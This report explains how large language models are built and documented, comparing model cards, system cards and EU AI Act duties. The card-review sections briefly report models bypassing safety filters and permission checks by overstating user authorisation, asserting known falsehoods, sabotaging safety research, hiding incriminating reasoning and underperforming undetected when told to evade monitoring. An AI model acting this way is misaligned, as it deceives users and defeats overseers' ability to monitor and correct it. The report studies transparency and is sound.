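# Documentation of AI Development: What Records Contain and What They Reveal About a Model's Reasoning

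## How an AI model is made and which documents describe it

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Making one takes months of work on data, training and testing. The people who do that work produce public reports, files for regulators, code, logs and saved copies of the unfinished model, all of which count as documentation of AI development. A hospital that wants to buy a model might use this documentation to find out how the model did on medical tests. Someone whose loan application a model has rejected may want to know how the model arrived at the rejection. That question is harder, and it is not obvious that any of the documentation helps answer it.

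### From raw text to a released product

Developers publish little about how they make their most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists this as a gap in the evidence. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. In November 2026 it released six models with their training data, code and logs, and described the whole process in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest of the six is a convenient example because so much of its history is public.

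Developers start by gathering text, much of it from the web, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a standard format. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. The K2 Team used a lot of synthetic text, about 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word).

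The next stage, pre-training, uses most of the computing power. The numbers inside the model, called weights, start out arbitrary. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program compares this with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly so that the right token would have been a little more probable. It repeats this process over the training text, which for the K2 flagship was 15.1 trillion tokens. The model picks up rules of grammar and facts about chemistry because they help it predict, without anyone entering them. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. The K2 Team then continued the same training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a stage it calls mid-training. During this stage, it increased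 the length of text the model could handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can work with. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, something scores each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people who choose the better of two answers, or from an automatic check, such as running the code the model has written. An outcome score rewards the result without specifying how the model should reach it. The K2 Team trained five separate versions of its flagship this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain. It merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. The team found in testing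 that the merged model handled unfamiliar formats poorly, and fixed this with a final round of training on examples.

Testing continues throughout this process. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which outside testers sometimes examine too.

Developers usually release more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The difference can matter a lot when someone is trying to work out what caused a refusal. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. A user whose biology question goes unanswered may be unable to tell whether the weights or a separate filter was responsible.

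The system card for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the updated versions ten weeks later. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw no meaningful difference between the new system card's summary of training and the earlier ones.

### What the process leaves behind

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A weight of 0.02, for example, shrinks the signal on one connection to a fiftieth of its strength. The K2 flagship has about 379 billion weights, which take up 758 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes each.

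Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while it processes an input. When a user's question contains the word "coffee", the K2 flagship holds a list of 6,144 activations for that token and revises the list at each of its 61 layers. This produces about 375,000 numbers per token, even counting only what each layer passes to the next. Unlike weights, which stay the same from one user to another, activations are computed anew each time and disappear after the answer unless someone has arranged to keep them.

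A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. The K2 Team, for instance, began its flagship's reward training from the checkpoint it saved at the end of mid-training. It has published 380 checkpoints across the six models.

The fourth item is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that starts out high up, ends up ground, and stays dry until someone drowns it. One model immediately answered that it was a sugar cube. A reasoning model first wrote out what each line might suggest, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, noted that height and drowning have little to do with pencils or candles, and settled on a coffee bean. The first model also gave a line-by-line justification, but wrote it after the answer.

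*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls visible steps like these externalized reasoning, because an observer can inspect them, and contrasts them with computation that stays in a model's hidden internal states. A single pass through a model's layers has a fixed depth, so the model cannot compute for longer on a harder problem within that pass, but it can write down a partial result, read it back as input and continue from there. The written steps may not reflect what determined the answer, and researchers call them faithful when they do. A correct answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. For example, a model asked to name the fallacy that treats missing evidence as proof can answer correctly by recalling a definition from its training text, without any reasoning.

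### Why there is no rulebook

*Agentic Software* (2026) defines a traditional program as computing resources, an environment to run in, and a set of deterministic decision rules in source code. Engineers have to write all of those rules before the program receives any input. For example, a bank's old loan program might contain a line that refuses anyone with an income under £20,000. An engineer can find, read and change that rule, and if the bank wrote a specification beforehand, anyone can check the rule against it.

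A language model also has source code, and the K2 Team published 17 repositories of it. But this code consists of instructions for preparing data, multiplying numbers and adjusting weights, and a person could read every line without finding the rule used to answer a riddle or decide on a loan. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Whatever determines the loan decision is spread over a great many weights, and no engineer put it there by hand. The model may also give a different answer when asked the same question again.

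The nearest equivalent to a specification is a statement of what the developer hopes for. Anthropic's is Claude's constitution, which describes the values it wants the model to have, and its post-training aims for behaviour that fits them. When a model departs from its constitution, there is no faulty line of code to find, as there would be in a loan program that breaks its specification, so the developer has to discover the departure by testing. For example, Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

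Documents about models are therefore unusual by the standards of software engineering. Developers can describe what went into a model and measure what comes out, but they mostly have to omit what happens in between, where a software specification would be most exact.

### Whose decisions?

This makes the phrase "recording decisions" ambiguous. It can mean recording the decisions people made about the model. The K2 Team, for example, chose a training mix with a lot of web text because that mix had the best predicted test scores at full scale. For two of its smaller models, it started the coding training from a checkpoint that had already learned mathematics, which worked better than the obvious starting point. Choices like these have a person, a date and usually a reason attached, and the team says developers seldom release them.

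The phrase can also mean the decisions a model makes about its inputs: to answer "coffee bean", to refuse the biology question, to reject the applicant. (Calling such an output a decision is a convenience, and commits nobody to the view that a model deliberates.)

Both meanings appear in *AI System Documentation* (2024), in which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) drew on comments from companies, campaigners and trade bodies about what developers should record. The consultancy Accenture thought that tracing "the decision making of the human developers" would help find the source of a model's bias. STM, a publishers' association, wanted a record of inputs and outputs so that scientists could reproduce AI-assisted results. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, went further and wanted developers to disclose how a system is structured,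 how they trained it and on what data, so that people could understand "how and why the system makes particular decisions".

That last request is based on the assumption that a good enough record of the developers' choices will explain the model's choices. This is true of the bank's old program, because the engineers' choices are the program's rules, but it needs to be shown for a trained model.

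### The documents by name

| Document | What it is | Whose decisions it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A structured description of one dataset: its origin, its contents, how people collected and cleaned it, and which uses suit it | Those of the people who built the dataset |
| Model card | A structured public description of a model's uses, tests and limitations | The developers', plus summary scores for the model's outputs |
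| System card | A longer public report on a model as released, including safety tests and safeguards | The developers', plus test scores and some sample outputs |
| Technical file | The set of documents a developer assembles to show regulators that a product meets legal requirements | Mainly the developers' |
| Log | An automatic, time-stamped record of events as they happen | Either, depending on what it tracks |
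| Audit trail | A linked series of records from which a reviewer can reconstruct who or what did which thing, and when | Either, and sometimes both |

People use the names of these documents loosely. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes system cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed, a definition that would also fit many model cards. One document can also contain another. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log as a chapter.

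The word "log" needs the most care because it can refer to different kinds of records. The K2 Team's logs track how 58 training runs went, while a company that runs a chatbot may keep logs of what users typed and what the model replied. Nobody could reconstruct a conversation from a training log or learn from a chat log what data went into the model.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

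A model is transparent to the extent that information about it is available. It is explainable to the extent that someone can explain to a person why it produced a given output, and interpretable to the extent that people understand its internal computation.

A model can have any one of these properties without the others. The K2 flagship is about as transparent as a large model gets, but a researcher who has downloaded all 379 billion weights still cannot read off why it preferred one word to another. Explaining an output does not require looking inside the model. If a loan officer raises the income on a rejected application, resubmits it and gets an approval, the officer can tell the applicant that a higher income would have changed the result, but still doesn't know how the model reached either decision. A company could also, in principle, understand the inside of its model rather well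 and publish none of what it knows.

The definitions above are one choice among several. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found that some writers separate interpretability from explainability while others treat them as the same thing. *Transparent AI* (2025) comes close to the usage here, where interpretability concerns how a model functions internally and explainability concerns why it made a particular decision. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, nearly reverses the terms. It uses explainability for a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability for what the system's output means, given its purpose. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), China's standards committee TC260 wants developers to keep improving explainability and predictability, and includes a system's internal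 structure and "reasoning logic" under that heading. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) carries a correction because its definition of explainability came from a paper that had offered it as a definition of interpretability.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) counts model cards and system cards as explainability tools. Under the definitions used in this report, a card provides transparency, but it would rarely explain a particular output to the person who received it. So if a regulator asks for "explainability", one developer might send a system card and another an analysis of activations, and each could cite a respectable source to argue that it had complied.

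With enough persistence, the rejected loan applicant might obtain the cards, the technical file, the logs, the reasoning trace, the checkpoints, and even the activations from the moment of the rejection. Which of these, if any, would show the applicant how the model reasons?

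## Model cards and system cards: what they contain and leave out

Cards are the easiest of these documents for the loan applicant to get, because developers post them online. The idea grew out of research on programs that analyse faces. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Customers could not have learned of this gap from an overall accuracy figure alone.

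### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record, organized under nine headings, in which the developer breaks down test results by groups of people and by conditions of use. The paper includes an example card for a small model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Field | What the developer writes | The smile detector's card |
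|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version, what type of model, how they trained it, licence, contact | A neural network for images, first trained to recognise faces, then adjusted to detect smiles |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, or describing photos to blind people; unsuitable for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that might change the results | Age and gender, because the test photos had labels for these |
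| Metrics | Which measures of performance, which cut-off values, how uncertain the figures are | Four kinds of error rate, with a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Which test data, why, and how the developer prepared them | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same for the training data, where possible | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, then for factors combined | Error rates for men, women, younger and older people, and combinations such as older men |
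| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, possible harms | The photos show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, further tests needed | No labels for skin type, which is a known source of unequal errors |

When the detector reported a smile on an older man's face, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. Model cards were designed to reveal this kind of result. The detector might have mistaken wrinkles for smile lines, or its training data might have included too few older men, but the card gives no way to tell which. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to understand how the model works or to seek a remedy. An older man could cite the error rate for his group when seeking a remedy, but the card would help him much less in understanding how the model works.

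When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they included an exception for the training data field. If the data was proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement, they asked for only basic facts, such as how the groups were distributed in the data.

Gebru, Morgenstern, Vecchione and colleagues had proposed a fuller treatment of data in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics. Their questions follow the life of a dataset: why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. One is whether the people in the data consented to its collection. Gebru and colleagues didn't want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped that answering the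 questions would make dataset creators reflect on their work.

### From models to systems

A smile detector does one job, so its developer can list its uses and test each of them. A social network's feed is harder to describe this way because several models rank the posts and other software removes some of them. A card for any one model would not explain why a post reached the top, so Meta published a pilot "system card" for Instagram's feed ranking in February 2022. A few weeks later, OpenAI used the same name for a report on the risks of its image generator DALL-E 2.

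OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, set the pattern for today's system cards. It ran to 60 pages and covered tests by more than 50 outside experts, the refusals OpenAI had trained into the model, and its usage rules and monitoring. The technical report published with it left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons. Without the model's size, part of the first field in Mitchell's table would be blank.

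Anthropic used the name "model card" for its Claude 3 models in 2024 and changed to "system card" in 2025. There is a practical case for the change, because a card for the weights alone would leave out the effects of instructions added by a product. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the safety instructions that the site adds to every conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

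Despite the newer name, a system card can include results for the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on difficult user conversations that OpenAI ran without the released product's safeguards, because it wanted to measure the model's own behaviour. Anthropic notes for each result whether it tested Fable or Mythos. A reader who skips these notes could easily mistake the model's results for the product's.

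### What a 2026 card contains

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about 210 pages. It begins with a four-page summary and a five-page table of contents, and the rest divides as follows.

| Chapter | Pages | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | A short account of training, crowd workers and testing |
| Catastrophic risk | 31 | Human-run trials and automated tests on biology, chemistry and AI research |
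| Cybersecurity | 14 | Attempts to find and exploit software flaws; attacks on the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Responses to harmful and harmless requests; tests on mental health, child safety and bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious tasks; instructions hidden in web pages and files |
| Alignment | 49 | Simulated conversations, monitoring of internal use, a review of training, analysis of the model's internals |
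| Model welfare | 27 | Interviews with the model; its choices between tasks |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores on tests of coding, science, office work, health and languages |
| Appendix | about 5 | Interview questions; websites blocked during one test |

The longest chapter, on alignment, covers whether the model acts as its developer intends. Much of it would be irrelevant in a model card for a smile detector. For example, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

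The November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 keeps the same order of chapters, as Mowshowitz's walkthrough shows. In one of the card's studies, people worked on demanding scientific tasks with the model's help. In a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of what was new or important, a difference that a single score for biology would have hidden.

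OpenAI's Astra card uses similar kinds of evidence in a different order. Its alignment chapter is about 23 pages long. The next 28 pages cover monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, chiefly by reading the model's reasoning trace. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks in simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also contributed evaluations.

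OpenAI also expanded the Astra card after its release. Within four weeks it had added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. Readers may therefore have to look in an appendix to one model's card to find what OpenAI disclosed about another. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documented another model in October, under many of the same headings. The OpenAI card for GPT-6.2, from 17 November, is a separate document and moves the assessment of catastrophic risks from near the end to near the beginning.

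Google has stayed closer to the 2019 format. Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is only a few pages long and covers the model's inputs and outputs, architecture, training data, hardware, test scores, intended uses and limitations. Google put the detailed assessment of severe risks in a separate report. Unlike some much longer cards, the Gemini card gives the type of architecture, a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each token.

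### What the cards leave out

Both long cards have a section on how the developer made the model. Anthropic's is about half a page long, and OpenAI's is three paragraphs, the last of which is about comparing scores with earlier models. The table compares the two sections.

| Item | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights (parameter count) | Absent | Absent |
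| Architecture | Absent | Absent |
| Training data | Kinds of source, web crawler, cleaning methods, cut-off date of June 2026; no amounts or proportions | "Diverse datasets", with filtering that includes reducing personal information |
| Reward design | An aim: behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution | A method: reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers |
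| Failed or abandoned training runs | Absent | Absent |
| Reasons for training choices | Absent | Absent, beyond the general benefits of reasoning |

In June, the AI newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* similarly reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the earlier Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods. The K2 Team's release shows that developers can publish most of this information, at least when they aren't protecting a commercial product.

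Developers can also disclose less from one card to the next. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* listed three sources of training data: public information on the internet, information from third parties, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. The training section of the Astra card, published nine months later, lists none of them. Simula reviewed the Fable 5 card and found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data and inflate the scores. Simula still judged Anthropic more forthcoming about contamination than OpenAI or Google.

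Later chapters add a little detail. Anthropic's alignment chapter includes about seven pages on its review of training, with sections on whether the model mentioned being graded and on cheating for reward. OpenAI has a section on training its model in values, and credits Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". This identifies which parts of training changed, but a reader would also need to know what the graders rewarded before and after.

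The parameter count is probably the least useful of the missing items for understanding a model's behaviour. Learning that a model had 400 billion weights rather than 300 billion wouldn't help the loan applicant understand the rejection. Details of the reward design would be more useful. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and so gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic doesn't give the cause in its summary. It could be a change in the penalty for wrong answers, or new training data that made the model more willing to guess.

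The cards are better at explaining release decisions. Anthropic explains that it kept a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters because the model had become more capable, and accepts that they will block some harmless work. OpenAI explains that it tightened its internal security when it realised that Astra might reach its highest level of cyber capability. But the cards don't always give the rule behind a decision. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have crossed it.

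### How complete are cards in general?

The large study of ordinary model cards, by Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 44% of the models on the site had a card, and these accounted for about 90% of downloads. Roughly three quarters of the cards had something in the training section, but fewer than a fifth had anything on evaluation or limitations, and only about 2% covered environmental impact. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and adding these cards was moderately associated with more downloads afterwards.

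Those proportions are almost the reverse of what Anthropic and OpenAI publish, where evaluation takes up most of the card and training about a page. This is probably partly because someone who shares a small model can paste in its training settings within a minute but may have no budget for testing. A leading developer has a large testing team and competitors who would like to see its training settings.

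*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering everything they disclose about their flagship models, not just the cards. The average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before, but the researchers had also revised the indicators and added companies, so the fall does not measure only a change in behaviour. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release, which fits the gaps in the Anthropic and OpenAI cards.

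*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) produced a very different ranking. Its researchers read the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. They then built a scoring scheme with 23 subsections and had language models apply it to 50 models, for less than $3 in total. The most striking difference between the schemes is in xAI's score, which was near 80% here, as were Anthropic's and Microsoft's. Most providers scored below 60%.

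Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each scheme counts. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety evaluation and critical risks, so a company that reports many safety tests can score well while disclosing little about its data. The index gives much more weight to data, computing power and use. Automated scoring can also detect a section on deception more easily than it can assess the quality of the tests in it.

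A 2025 thematic analysis compiled a broader checklist of 43 ethical requirements from 26 sets of ethics guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. Developers wrote mostly about capabilities and reliability, and tended to neglect explainability, fairness and users' autonomy. Ten cards is a small sample, but the neglect of explainability matters to the loan applicant, who would find plenty about how well a model performs and very little about how to explain its decisions.

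### Is a 300-page card still a card?

The Anthropic card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, runs to 319 pages, more than 150 times the upper limit Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Most of the original fields still appear in it or in the shorter card that followed, including test results, limitations, and a link to a policy on permitted uses. But the cards mostly no longer allow the quick comparison between models that a common short format would. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards generally can't be compared with new ones, because the tests and graders change.

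People have started to bring back the short format. Free Systems' *Model Cards* condenses the documents from several developers into a set of trading cards, so that readers can compare models and spot gaps in the reporting. Even people who review every release have to skip parts of the full documents. The reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* glossed over whatever had changed little since the cards for the previous three models.

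The longer a card is, the more it also matters where the developer puts bad news. Simula pointed to a test by the UK institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card included the result, but Simula thought Anthropic had placed it quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic was more open in the four-page summary of the September card, which reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

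There is still a good argument for long cards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarks that much of a card is exactly what one would expect but has to be there "in case something goes wrong". After an accident, investigators will want to know what the developer tested and found, and a two-page card would be of little use to them. So a 300-page card is better described as a test report with a release decision attached, and the summary at the front serves as the card.

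How much the extra pages reveal about the model's reasoning depends on what they contain. The two pages of healthcare results in the September card help a hospital choose a model, and twenty would help more. But test results describe decision patterns, meaning regularities in which outputs a model gives to which inputs. Another hundred pages of results would describe those patterns in finer detail without showing the reasoning behind them. Similarly, the smile detector's card could have added error rates for a dozen more age groups without settling whether wrinkles were the problem.

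Judging by the headings, only about seven of the 210 pages in the September card deal directly with the model's internals or its control over its written reasoning. OpenAI devotes far more space to the subject, with 28 pages on monitorability. Those pages are mainly about how much an observer can learn from Astra's reasoning traces, which was less than from its predecessor's. Astra was better able to control what it wrote in the traces and less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected.

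## What the law requires developers to record, compared with the cards

Developers choose most of what goes into a card. A documentation duty, meaning a legal obligation to write, keep, publish or hand over information about an AI model or system, limits that choice. Most of these duties concern how a developer designed, trained and tested a model, and regulators often receive the documents and keep them confidential. A few laws give a person the right to an explanation of a particular decision, which would be more useful to the rejected loan applicant.

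### The technical file for high-risk systems

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets the most detailed duties. The longest apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, law enforcement and judging creditworthiness. The second covers AI that serves a safety function in products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. The Act also distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a loan-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

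Article 11 requires the provider to write a technical file showing that the system complies with the Act. The file is for national authorities and "notified bodies", the independent organisations that check certain products before sale. Amendments published in July 2026 also let an equality body investigating discrimination request the file through the national authority, but the applicant has no right to see it.

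*Annex IV* of the EU AI Act lists what the file must contain, under nine headings. Some items, such as intended purpose, limitations and accuracy for particular groups of people, also appear in model cards. Others go well beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. The provider must describe its key design choices and the rationale and assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. The file must also include datasheets on the training data, a description of the computing resources used, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

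For the loan scorer, the file might record that the developers trained it to predict missed payments over two years and left out postcodes because these were too closely linked to ethnicity. A file is a good place for the developers' decisions and their reasons.

Annex IV also requires providers to describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, which sounds more like an account of how the system decides. For a traditional loan program, the general logic could be the rules themselves, such as refusing anyone with an income under £20,000. For a trained model, the provider could write that a neural network turns 40 facts about an applicant into a probability of default, and that the system recommends rejection when the probability is above 8%. This would be accurate and might well be enough, since the annex doesn't define "general logic". But the same description would apply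 to every decision the system makes, so an applicant couldn't learn from it why their application failed and a neighbour's succeeded.

Another item, "the relevance of the different parameters", is hard to apply to a large model. If "parameters" means inputs, a provider could report, for example, that income matters more than age. But elsewhere the Act counts a model's weights as parameters, and nobody can describe the relevance of each of the K2 flagship's 379 billion parameters.

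Annex IV requires the provider to assess which technical measures would help deployers, the people who use the system, interpret the system's outputs, and to describe the measures it has put in place. This is the closest the annex comes to covering a model's reasoning. For a loan scorer, one such measure might be a list of the factors that most affected each score. The annex doesn't prescribe a method for producing the list or a test of whether it matches what the model computed.

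Recital 71, part of the Act's non-binding explanatory introduction, lists the purposes of the records as tracing how a system was developed, verifying compliance and monitoring the system in use. An inspector can do much of that without knowing how the model combines its inputs, so leaving this out of the required records is less of an oversight than it may seem.

Small and medium-sized companies can give the same information on a simpler form, and the July amendments extended this option to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. The Commission must design the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

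### What a system must log

Unlike the technical file, which covers the system as a whole, logs cover its individual uses. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* states that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

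The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a train station with a police database. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. After a wrongful arrest, an investigator could use the log to find the photograph and the officers who approved the match, but the log would not have to show which features of the face led to the match.

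Article 12 does not list the specific items a loan scorer must log. A log with the time, application number, model version and score would probably serve most of the article's purposes. The applicant's lawyer could use it to establish that the system was used, and which version, and perhaps to rerun the application. A provider could also save a reasoning trace, but the article does not require it.

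The Act also sets different retention periods. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical file for ten years after the system goes on the market, while Article 19 requires them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A job candidate who complained after a year might therefore find the file intact and the log of the rejection gone. (Banks keep their logs under the separate rules for financial records.)

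### Which duties apply in December 2026

None of the duties described so far applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards, which would have left companies to demonstrate compliance without a finished benchmark. The official text also mentions delays in setting up national authorities.

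| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the EU's AI Office from 2 August 2026 |
| Technical file and logs, Annex III uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Technical file and logs, AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| The same duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

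The delay has effects beyond the new start date, because the high-risk rules mostly don't apply retroactively. A system already on the market when they start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. An explanatory passage on EUR-Lex extends this exemption to further units of the same type and model, so a provider could keep selling an unchanged loan scorer after December 2027 without ever writing the file. Data protection and banking law would still apply to it.

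### General-purpose models: four duties and a form

The rules are in force for general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

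Of these documents, only the training summary has to be public. The technical documentation must describe how the model was trained and tested and include the evaluation results. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees it only on request.

Article 53 lets providers use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't follow the code has to show compliance another way. Under the code's documentation chapter, a provider can record everything in the *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who may receive each item. The table gives the items that matter most for comparison with the cards, and the word counts in it are recommendations.

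| Item in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of weights | To two significant figures | As a range, such as 100 to 500 billion | As the same range |
| Stages of training and what the model is designed to optimise for, in about 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Decision rationale", in about 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
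| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data, in about 300 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| How the provider cleaned and processed data, in about 300 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to address bias in the data, in about 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |
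| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

"Decision rationale" is the item most likely to mislead someone looking for an account of a model's reasoning. The form defines it as how and why the provider made key design choices in training, so the K2 Team's reason for using a lot of web text would belong there. The form has no field for explaining why the model rejected a loan.

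The form nevertheless supplies much of what the cards leave out, including the parameter count, the architecture and the reasons for training choices, but it has no place for failed training runs. The two fields on the training process and the reasons for it come to about 600 words, so a provider could fill in the form properly and still give the AI Office only an outline of how it designed its rewards.

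Most of a 2026 card consists of test results. The form has no field for them, even though Article 53 requires providers to document the results of evaluation. An official who wanted a full picture of Fable 5.1 would have to read both the card and the form.

Access to the form is also restricted. An authority's request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities must go through the AI Office, and everyone who receives the information must protect trade secrets. Under the code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, providers must update the documentation when relevant facts change and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. This is an advantage over a web page, which a developer can revise without leaving the earlier version in place. The code also encourages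 providers to consider publishing some of the information, but does not require it.

Providers of free and open-source models don't need to keep the technical documentation or write the information for other companies if the model's weights, architecture and usage information are public and the model doesn't pose "systemic risk". The exemption is reasonable for a release as thorough as the K2 Team's. But a company could qualify by publishing a model's weights with a short description, and it would then have no duty to record why it trained the model as it did.

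### What the bank can find out from its supplier

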